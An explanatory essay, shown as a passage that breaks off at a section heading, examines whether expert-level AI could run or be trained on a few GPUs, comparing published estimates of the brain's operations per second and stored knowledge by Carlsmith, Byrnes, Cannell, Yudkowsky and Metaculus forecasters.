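# Is human-level intelligence possible on a small compute budget? The argument from the brain's size and training data

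## The argument, its premises and its three possible conclusions

Some AI researchers believe that a computer program could match the best human experts using only a few hundred graphics processors (GPUs, the parallel chips on which most AI models run), or even one. Their evidence is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kg, draws about 20 watts and reaches expert skill on the experience of a single lifetime. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and AI companies train language models on more text than a person would hear and read in tens of thousands of lifetimes. The researchers reason that if a brain can reach expert skill with so little, a machine could too. Today's systems would then be large because of the methods used to build them, and expert thought itself might need far less hardware and data.

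The brain is an existence proof, an example which shows that something is possible without showing how to build it. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) applies this to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a program with the general abilities of a person): "the problem must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, adds that success is likely but not logically guaranteed. The same essay argues against using the brain's size to estimate *when* AGI will arrive, so one can accept the existence proof and still distrust most of the numbers that people derive from it.

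Both the learning half and the hardware half of the argument are old. Alan Turing, in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, suggested that programmers write a machine with the mind of a child and then educate it, instead of writing an adult mind by hand. The best-known early version of the hardware half is from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he extrapolated past trends and predicted that hardware able to match the brain would appear in cheap machines in the 2020s. He estimated how much computing a robot needs to do the retina's job, multiplied that by the ratio of brain size to retina size, and got about 100 trillion instructions a second. A gaming card on sale in January 2023 does about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second, so he was close to right on raw speed. In his earlier book *Mind Children* (1988), he forecast "human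 equivalence in 40 years", but readers still disagree about whether he meant thinking machines by 2028 or only computers fast enough to run them.

### Units and terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers. A FLOP count measures the total work in a job, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures speed. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 1e15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. A data-centre GPU of the 2022 generation does about 1e15 FLOP/s at low precision (with coarsely rounded numbers), or nearly 1e20 FLOP in a day. Here, a "modest cluster" means one to about a thousand GPUs, so its ceiling is about 1e18 FLOP/s.

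Running compute is the speed, in FLOP/s, that a finished system needs to work at human pace. Training compute is the total number of FLOP needed to produce that system from an untrained starting point. The two can differ greatly, and the difference is not the same for brains as for machines. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, compares them in a side note to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the post that sets out most of the case for cheap hardware. He estimates that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work. For AI systems, he quotes Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio is perhaps several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap.

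An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers usually compare parameters to synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Nobody has established that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, and Byrnes thinks the brain holds far less learned information than its synapse count would suggest. Language models read text in tokens, which average a little less than a word each.

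### The five premises

Authors rarely set the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. Expert thinking is the work of a physical brain, and a computer could do the same work.
2. That work amounts to a modest number of operations per second and a modest amount of memory.
3. The brains of the best experts are much like other people's.
4. Experts learn from one lifetime of experience, which is a modest quantity of data.
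5. Nothing spoils the comparison: evolution and culture supply no large hidden input, and silicon carries no large penalty against neurons.

Hardly anyone in this debate spends long on the first premise. In his report on the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joe Carlsmith accepts at the outset that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle perform any cognitive task the brain can, and asks how powerful they must be. Byrnes mentions people who expect AGI never to arrive, but those he has in mind dispute the second premise, arguing that AGI would take an exorbitant, even impossible, amount of computing and electricity.

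Most of the published estimates concern the second premise, which is numerical. In the summary of his report, Carlsmith writes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's figures and argues that 1e14 FLOP/s is a conservative upper bound. Besides performing enough operations per second, a processor must store what the system has learned and fetch it fast enough to use.

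In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) makes the sweeping claim that humanity is 8 billion copies of basically one brain design, any of which can learn to do industrial design or pilot a new robot remotely. The same design, unmodified, took humans from the savannah to farming, science and rockets. This is good evidence that humans share a general ability to learn, but weaker evidence about experts, because it doesn't explain why so few people do first-rate science.

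The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the fourth premise with a simple estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He thinks this gap puts people on a different scaling curve, meaning a different relation between data, size and performance, and that enlarging present models will not close it. But his estimate concerns sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill. A learner that needs few examples might still do a great deal of computation on each, so the estimate does not show how much hardware the learning takes.

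The fifth premise covers the ways the comparison could mislead, which fall into two unrelated groups. One concerns inputs that are missed by counting only a single lifetime. Byrnes describes and mostly rejects the view that evolution built so much fine-tuned machinery into the brain that the brain resembles a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes. Patel replies to a version of this view that the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold the contents of a trained frontier model.

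The other part is about the move from neurons to chips, where the error could go in either direction. Byrnes thinks that one substrate may suit the algorithm behind human intelligence far better than the other. For example, he suspects that the whole cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, is a workaround for the slowness of nerve signals, a problem chips would not have. In the comments under Byrnes's 2023 post, Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI hardware, points to an advantage for the brain. GPUs reach their advertised speed only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, which contain few zeros. The brain's connections are sparse, so most of the multiplications a GPU did to imitate them would be by zero.

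### Three conclusions

People draw three conclusions from these premises, often in one breath. The premises give them very unequal support.

The most modest conclusion is that some possible program would work at expert level on a modest cluster, whether or not anybody ever writes it. This requires that the brain be computable (premise 1), that it need few operations and little memory (premise 2), and that silicon not be hopelessly ill-suited to the job (the second half of premise 5). It requires no premise about learning. Even if evolution supplied nearly all of what makes an expert over hundreds of millions of years, and the greatest scientists had freakish brains, each of those brains still fitted inside a skull and ran at the speed of neurons. Proving that a lifetime of data is a small part of what makes an expert therefore wouldn't weaken this conclusion.

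Cheap training is the claim that a modest cluster could also produce such a program from an untrained start. This claim needs all five premises. If evolution supplied a large hidden input, the builder would have to use compute to supply it too. The similarity of brains also matters, because a great scientist may be a lucky result, one in many millions of upbringings that started from nearly the same design. A builder who did not know what the luck consisted of might have to repeat the training run many times, and each run would add to the total compute.

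Even if human-level intelligence is trainable on one GPU, the training could take twenty years. A brain working at 1e14 FLOP/s performs about 6e22 FLOP in that time (about 6e8 seconds). One processor of equal speed would also need twenty years, while a thousand would need about a week if the work divides neatly among them. Forecasters call this kind of estimate the lifetime anchor. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* discusses a version that centres on 1e24 FLOP before a large correction for the inefficiency of computers.

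Another possible conclusion, discovery, is that researchers will find the program. The five premises do not imply this, even together. It needs a further premise, that people working with the methods, money and time they are likely to have will find the right design. An existence proof shows only that such a design exists. Discovery also does not require training to take little compute. A company might produce an expert-level program on an enormous cluster and then compress it to run on a small one. Researchers would then have found a program that runs on little compute, even though training one might still take a lot.

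*Foom & Doom 1* contains all three conclusions in their strong forms. Byrnes expects that somebody will sooner or later find a new kind of AI, different from the language model, with human-level ability at human speed on something like one consumer gaming GPU, "not just for inference, but even for training from scratch" (inference means running a finished model). He puts its training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. He bases this on his opinions about what the brain computes and refers readers to his 2023 post. There he argues at length that running such an AI would take little compute, but he covers training only in the short side note with the factor of 20, which assumes that an artificial learner would keep the brain's ratio of training to running. The stronger claim, about training, may be correct, but he has published much less argument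 for it.

### What "human-level" means

Estimates of the hardware needed for human-level AI depend on what each author counts as human-level, and the standards differ a good deal. In 2023, Byrnes set a high standard, the ability to invent new science and technology on a par with John von Neumann, the mathematician who contributed to quantum theory, game theory and the design of the computer. In 2025, he also used a practical test, whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

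The physicist Anthony Aguirre set a lower bar in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (2019), a public question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Any of three achievements by 2075 would meet it: a full emulation of a brain, a machine that passes a strong Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person through conversation), or a system that matches human intelligence.

Byrnes suggests that the lower bar may require the larger computer. A much enlarged language model might pass the Metaculus test by brute force, but it would need a huge machine to do so. He is confident that von Neumann's kind of science requires new ideas, and those same ideas could make the program small. The disagreement is partly about which program people will be measuring.

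### The spread of published answers

Yudkowsky's figures are the lowest. In an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted by Byrnes, he said that a superintelligence could probably get human-equivalent thought at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if the best that *humans* could ever do, after a hundred or perhaps a thousand years of trying, was AGI on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim, and he finds the first hard to believe. Handling live video takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which already seems to be more than a 286 can do. The chip can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the necessary knowledge.

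In January 2023, Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, then the top consumer card, would be enough to run AGI as capable as von Neumann at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at no less than a fifth of human speed. In June 2024 he raised his upper limit for the information stored in the brain tenfold but left both probabilities unchanged. Both are conditional on people already knowing how to build such a system and having had about three years to make it efficient, so neither is his estimate of the chance that anyone will build it.

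Cannell's estimates are higher, and they depend more on memory than on arithmetic. Byrnes reports Cannell's view that training an AGI would take around 1,000 GPUs. In the comments, Cannell estimates that running a model with the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 100 RTX 4090s, because a single card cannot read stored numbers from memory fast enough.

Aguirre's 2019 question on Metaculus collects forecasts of the compute needed to run a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. When Byrnes checked in early 2023, the median of 108 forecasters was 3e17 FLOP/s, which he called too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The median has moved only slightly towards his view since then. It was 1.1e17 in February 2025 and 1.6e17 in November 2025, when there were 126 forecasters.

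The table converts the estimates of running compute into numbers of GPUs, generously assuming that each GPU runs at its full speed of 1e15 FLOP/s. The figure for the 1995 computer is a rough estimate based on a clock rate of about 100 megahertz.

| Estimate | FLOP/s to run | Equivalent GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1995 home computer | about 1e8 | one ten-millionth |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 1e14 | 0.1 |
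| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 1e15 | 1 |
| Cannell, brain-sized model on GPUs | about 1e17 | 100 |
| Metaculus, lower quartile | 3.5e14 | 0.35 |
| Metaculus, median | 1.6e17 | 160 |
| Metaculus, upper quartile | 5.4e19 | 54,000 |

The estimates span more than eleven orders of magnitude. Some of that spread reflects ignorance, but the estimates also allow very different amounts of time for improvement: up to a thousand years for Yudkowsky, three for Byrnes and five for Metaculus. Most of the spread makes no difference to whether a modest cluster would be enough. Even the Metaculus median, which Byrnes cites as the opposing view, comes to a couple of hundred GPUs. Only forecasters in the upper part of the Metaculus distribution expect a machine too big to count as modest, though a quarter of the probability lies above 54,000 GPUs.

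Every figure taken from the human brain may also be too high, because evolution never selected brains for science. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Byrnes quotes, observed in 2018 that a machine can beat any human at chess using much less computation than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible. He guesses that a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both. He also said that the human brain is clearly better suited to science than to chess, and that nobody knows how much better.

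## How many operations a second the brain performs

The usual starting point for the second premise, that expert thought takes a modest number of operations a second, is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. One counts the signals that pass between brain cells. Another scales up from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do. The other two start from the brain's energy supply and the rate at which it moves information. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures.

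He compares his task to planning a brick bridge when one already stands nearby. Counting the old bridge's bricks gives a number that is certainly enough, though a better design might use far fewer. Likewise, the brain can show that some speed is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. He also assumes that the computer never has to wait for its memory, though real computers often do.

### Counting the signals between cells

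Neurons signal to each other with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a fibre to its synapses. At each synapse, a spike can release a chemical that pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down. When that voltage crosses a threshold, that neuron fires too. Carlsmith assumes that events inside a cell matter to thought only if they change the signals the cell sends. If he is right, a program that reproduced the signals could ignore most of the cell's chemistry.

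The main calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the spikes that each receives per second, and then by the FLOP it takes to model each arrival:

| | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1e14 | 0.1 | 1 | 1e13 |
| High | 1e15 | 1 | 100 | 1e17 |

The synapse count comes from about 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

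Neurons fire less often on average than most earlier authors assumed. They can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain the averages of 10 to 100 used in several older estimates. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. He estimated the average for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes a second. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, but they probably over-represent busy cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

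The number of FLOP per spike is the least certain input. One FLOP is enough if a spike only adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage. The addition needn't be precise, because synapses seem to store only a few bits each, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, estimates that this alone takes 40 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 more than covers this.

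A model must also compute when each neuron fires. This can add substantially to the total, even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, because a simulation usually checks every neuron at every time-step, perhaps a thousand times a second, whereas the average synapse gets one spike a second or less. The amount added depends on how much of the cell's physics the model includes. The simple unit of an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds, needs 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, needs about 1e15. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the currents through a neuron's membrane, need about 1e17, and Carlsmith thinks they contain more detail than the brain's tasks require.

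For learning, he again allows up to 100 FLOP per spike. Most of the candidate mechanisms seem to need little compute. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, takes about twice as much compute as running a network without training it, and slow changes such as the growth of new synapses happen too rarely to add much. But nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, and he lists learning among his largest uncertainties.

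All the parts fit between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike, noticed that allowing ten to a hundred times more would cover most of the complications, and rounded aggressively. He also could not check the method against a complete nervous system. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, since 1986, but when he wrote they had still not built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

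### Reasons to expect a lower number

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes uses this formula but argues for lower inputs. He thinks 1e14 synapses is a much better guess than 1e15. As far as he can tell, the larger number comes from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that rounds several quantities up and assumes every neuron has thousands of synapses, when only some kinds do. Carlsmith notes that about 50 billion of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with comparatively few synapses each, which gives Byrnes some support. Byrnes also prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and account for few synapses. These inputs give 1e13 to 1e14 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

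He then allows one FLOP per spike. He cites a paper on how neurons in the cortex combine their inputs, which he reads as describing little more than a few logical ANDs and ORs. Those would take much less computation than one FLOP. But he strongly suspects that the same cells also do other things, so he offers the paper only as a suggestive example.

Byrnes argues by analogy that the compute needed could be lower still. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated chip do the multiplication. This gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude more work, because the laptop has to keep track of thousands of components. Simulating neurons could likewise take far more work than running the brain's algorithm written directly for silicon, if programmers understood the algorithm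 well enough to write it that way.

In December 2025, Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who wanted to emulate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact emulators had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Carlsmith uses a chip to show that people who don't understand a system can overestimate how much it computes. Suppose neuroscientists found an Nvidia V100 GPU, didn't know how it worked, and counted one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. They would estimate 2e19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times its real speed. Carlsmith doesn't lower estimates for the brain on this basis, because he sees no way to tell how much to lower them. He adds that people who don't understand a system may also choose a level of detail too coarse to reproduce what it does, which would make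 their estimate too low.

Byrnes does reduce the figure by maybe a factor of 100, though he says he is "stating this without justification". He also expects a further reduction from leaving out functions such as smell, which he guesses is a factor of about 2, and a larger but uncertain one because evolution didn't design the brain for science.

Byrnes's upper bound of 1e14 is the top of his range for spikes at one FLOP each, before applying the factor of 100. The full discount would bring it to 1e12 or below. But Byrnes leaves out the work of computing when neurons fire, which Carlsmith's default estimate puts at 1e15. If that is right, Byrnes needs a tenfold saving to get back to 1e14. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could add up a neuron's inputs over a stretch of time and compute its spikes in one go, instead of checking every millisecond. The saving might come from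 there. Otherwise Byrnes has to rely on the calculator argument for it. A factor of ten seems modest beside the examples from electronics, although in those cases engineers knew how the original machine worked.

Some evidence from the brain also suggests that single neurons are too fine a unit. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain appears to use many of them to represent one quantity. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. A digital chip has no comparable noise to average away, so it might be able to track those ten or so quantities without simulating each neuron. Carlsmith says he would have looked into this first if he had had more time.

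### Reasons to expect a higher number

The estimates so far count a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a simulation instead has to update every synapse every millisecond, the estimate rises to at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, with one FLOP for each update. Carlsmith thinks that skipping the silent synapses is an engineering problem and that nothing about the brain's work forbids it, but it is a real problem on today's GPUs. In the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell accepts a rate of 1e14 spikes a second but estimates that running them on a GPU would take about 1e17 FLOP/s. He pads the sparse wiring with zeros, which gives 1e15 connections, and updates them 100 times a second.

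Dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs, could add far more operations. They can produce spikes of their own, though simple models treat them as passive wires. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is. According to Carlsmith's account of their 2020 preprint, they fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed biophysical simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each, and it explained about 95% of the variation in voltage. When they removed the currents from NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden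 layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from how those receptors respond.

Carlsmith calculated how much compute the large network needs. Its first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time-steps into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations for each millisecond of the cell's activity. The other six layers take 3.4 million more. The total is about 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron and about 2e21 for 100 billion neurons, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

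Carlsmith takes the result as a sign of possible hidden complexity, but he doesn't change his estimate much. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought that a smaller network would probably be enough. They also required very exact predictions, down to individual spikes, and many of the brain's computations may depend only on how often a cell fires. The amount of computation needed to predict a system is also a poor guide to what the system can compute. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't run software. The preprint proposes testing a neuron's abilities directly by teaching a living one a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

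The experiment compared two computer models and never involved a living cell, so it can't show how much of the cell's complexity matters to thought. It also gives some support to lower estimates. An earlier version of the preprint reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the biophysical simulation it imitated. Replacing the cell's physics with a learned imitation removed most of the computing time, and nobody has shown that it can't be reduced further.

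Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, gave Carlsmith a more general reason to think that modelling dendrites takes little extra compute. A dendrite is a tree, so it can't have more branches than inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up and applying one non-linear step at the end takes about 1,010 FLOP, if the step takes 10. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, raises the total to 1,120. Even with a branch for every input, the total would rise only about elevenfold. Carlsmith points out that this argument assumes the model already spends FLOP on every input at every time-step. If it spends them only when spikes arrive, as in his main calculation, then computing 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond could multiply the total by 100 or 1,000.

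The brain's other signalling systems seem to need less computation. Glia, the cells that are not neurons, do more than support the neurons around them. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes track evidence that the fish's current actions are failing, then trigger a change of behaviour. But glia are only about as numerous as neurons (the widely repeated older figure of ten to one was wrong), and by one estimate each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would only roughly double, which is a small change compared with the range of estimates.

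Chemical signals such as neuropeptides spread slowly through the space between cells and act on whole groups of neurons. In one well-studied case, it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptides. Eve Marder, who studies small neural circuits in crustaceans, told Carlsmith that slow and fast processes in the nervous system interact. If a model had to update all the slow variables as often as the fast ones, the slow variables could also require a lot of compute.

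Some researchers doubt that FLOP is a sensible unit for measuring what the brain does. Sarpeshkar points out that analogue circuits can add two numbers by joining two currents in a wire, while a digital chip needs a whole circuit for the same addition. Rosa Cao observed to Carlsmith that digital computers get their speed and reliability by making no use of most of what happens physically inside them. Brains may make use of it. Carlsmith replies that his estimates don't assume the brain does anything resembling a FLOP. They assume only that some number of FLOP/s could perform the same tasks, and he agrees that asking for the number "equivalent" to a brain is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. This answers the conceptual objection, but physical processes that come easily to a brain might still take many FLOP to imitate. He lists this among the reasons his range could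 be too low.

Some expert estimates are higher than his range. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), attendees estimated that the necessary level of detail would require between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s. The attendees were not a random sample, and a copy of a brain may have to preserve many details that a program could leave out if it only had to match the brain's abilities.

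### Comparing parts of the brain with machines

Scaling up from a part means taking the computing a machine uses to do the same job as one part of the brain, then scaling that figure up to the whole brain. This avoids having to decide which biological details matter. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the main report, gives two versions of this method.

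One method scales up from the retina to the whole brain, as Moravec did. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and that this takes about 1e9 calculations a second. The retina also does other things, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output on natural images need something like 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain, and the networks give 1e16 to 1e20. The same method applied to the same tissue thus gives results that span eight orders of magnitude. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his main range is too low, but he suspects that the networks do far more arithmetic than the task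 requires.

The other version uses the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, a network that matched human vision would need 100 times as much, or 1e12 FLOP/s, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The whole brain then comes to between 1e15 and 1e16 FLOP/s. His low and high cases run from 1e13 to 3e17. He calls the percentages "very made-up", and the result depends on them. The estimate is still weak evidence against figures far above 1e17, which would require both that recognising images uses a tiny share of the visual cortex and that current networks fall very far short of human vision.

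Byrnes and Cannell discuss a similar comparison with language in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Byrnes supposes that a tenth of the cortex does work similar to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that one forward and backward pass through the model resembles a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. Cannell estimates that such a pass takes about 8e11 FLOP. Together, these figures imply about 3e13 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, which is well inside the range from counting signals and below Byrnes's bound. But nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 does as much as 0.3 seconds of thought, and a person can do things with language that GPT-3 could not.

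### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7e21 bits a second. Its limit would be about 1e21 FLOP/s if each operation erased 8 bits, and about 1e19 FLOP/s if it used the multiplier circuits in present chips.

This sets a ceiling on how much ordinary digital arithmetic 20 watts can power, but not strictly on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. In theory, a system can carry out long computations while erasing very few bits, and the brain's operations need not resemble a chip's. Carlsmith still thinks the FLOP/s needed are unlikely to exceed the ceiling, and several experts he consulted were confident that the brain operates far below it.

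Aguirre uses the same limit to support very high estimates, because he would be surprised if biology had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of it. Byrnes answers that much of the brain's energy goes to things other than computing, such as carrying signals along the length of a nerve fibre. He also cites a figure from Carlsmith's report that a typical spike in the cortex dissipates more than ten billion times the basic thermal unit of energy, and doubts that a spike does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work. Measurements support Byrnes. In a 1998 study that Carlsmith cites, Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that neurons and synapses use 100,000 to 100 million times the thermodynamic minimum. The energy limit can therefore rule out absurdly large numbers, but it can't distinguish 1e14 from 1e17.

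The weakest evidence comes from communication. These estimates infer the brain's computing from how much information it moves internally, on the premise that a well-designed system keeps the two in balance. Christiano loosely estimates that the brain moves information no better than a V100 GPU, which would suggest 1e14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step in a standard test of how quickly supercomputers search a network. It multiplied the brain's rate by the 500 to 600 FLOP/s that supercomputers have for each such step per second, and got 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith vetted neither calculation. Both assume that brains have the same ratio of computing to communication as machines, and the answers differ by a factor of at least 100 depending on the machine chosen.

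### The verdict in GPUs

Carlsmith puts most weight on counting signals and finds the arguments for going below his range stronger than those for going above it. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 1e21 below 10%. A modest cluster's ceiling of 1e18 falls between these two figures, so they don't determine how likely such a cluster is to be enough. However, he thinks 1e17 already allows for more detail about when neurons fire than is needed, which suggests that he would think a modest cluster is probably enough.

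The table shows how many RTX 4090 gaming cards (8.3e13 FLOP/s each) or 2022 data-centre GPUs, running at full speed, would match each of the main figures. Data-centre chips on sale in 2026 are several times faster at low precision, so fewer would be needed.

| FLOP/s | Where the figure comes from | Gaming cards | Data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 1e15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 12 | 1 |
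| 1e17 | top of the range from counting signals | 1,200 | 100 |
| 1e21 | Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 12 million | 1 million |

Real programs seldom reach these speeds, especially on sparse networks. If Cannell is right about the size of this slowdown, even Byrnes's estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s becomes 1e17 on present GPUs, which would require 100 data-centre GPUs, still a modest cluster, instead of a single gaming card. Running Beniaguev's network for every neuron would take about 2e21 FLOP/s, or two million data-centre GPUs.

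## How much the brain stores and how fast it must be read

Byrnes's and Carlsmith's estimates imply that about one GPU could do the arithmetic for expert thought, but memory requirements could raise that number. Estimates of how much an expert-level program would have to store range from about 10 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a gaming card, to 100 terabytes (TB, or 100,000 GB), which would fill more than a thousand data-centre GPUs.

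Much of this range comes from measuring different things. Stored knowledge is the useful information a brain has learned, not counting repetition. Storage capacity is the most its synapses could hold, which can be far more. The third quantity, bandwidth, is the rate at which stored values reach the processor, in bytes per second (a byte is 8 bits).

### How much a person knows

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of learned information. He works it out from a language model:

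1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 700 GB at four bytes each. Byrnes guesses that coarser rounding and similar methods could shrink this to 100 GB with little loss of performance.
2. He guesses that the shrunken model would still hold 100 times as much as any person about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and the like. That leaves about 1 GB for the person.
3. From brain scans and studies of brain injuries, he estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores knowledge of this kind. If the rest of the cortex is equally full, the total is 10 GB.

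Later experiments give the first step some support. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models, some of them on random data. Random data contains no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise it. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-3 could hold about 79 GB, although the largest model they trained had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.

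Other tests give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter from experiments with made-up facts, which would give GPT-3 a capacity of 44 GB. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in another set of small models, which would give GPT-3 about 17 GB. All these figures are capacities, so GPT-3 may know less than they allow. They suggest that Byrnes's 100 GB is, if anything, too high.

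The second step matters more, and nobody has measured it. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that this step nearly assumes the conclusion, because how much capacity human-level language requires is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes replied by asking what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain. Programs already recognise speech, label images and control robots at least decently, and he believes each would compress to less than 1 GB. His challenge is reasonable, but going from decent to expert might take much more information than going from nothing to decent.

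Byrnes also checks his 10 GB total against the time available for learning. Storing that much in 25 years means permanently keeping about 100 bits every second, which seems to him too high, if anything. Research on behaviour also suggests a lower figure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people typing, moving, perceiving and remembering process only about 10 bits a second of information that affects the outcome of the task. Keeping all of it for 25 years would take about 1 GB. But the survey measured how fast people choose between outcomes, not how much they remember, and people may absorb much that no task reveals.

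In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 GB after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of people with exceptional memories. One of them, Kim Peek, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Zarncke assumed a megabyte per book, which makes 9 GB. Byrnes thinks efficient compression might reduce that much ordinary English text to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress. Nobody knows whether he could have memorised random letters as well, or whether he also stored what each page looked like. His case makes 10 GB an unsafe upper limit for what a brain can learn, though it doesn't show that an ordinary expert knows 100 GB.

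### How much the synapses could hold

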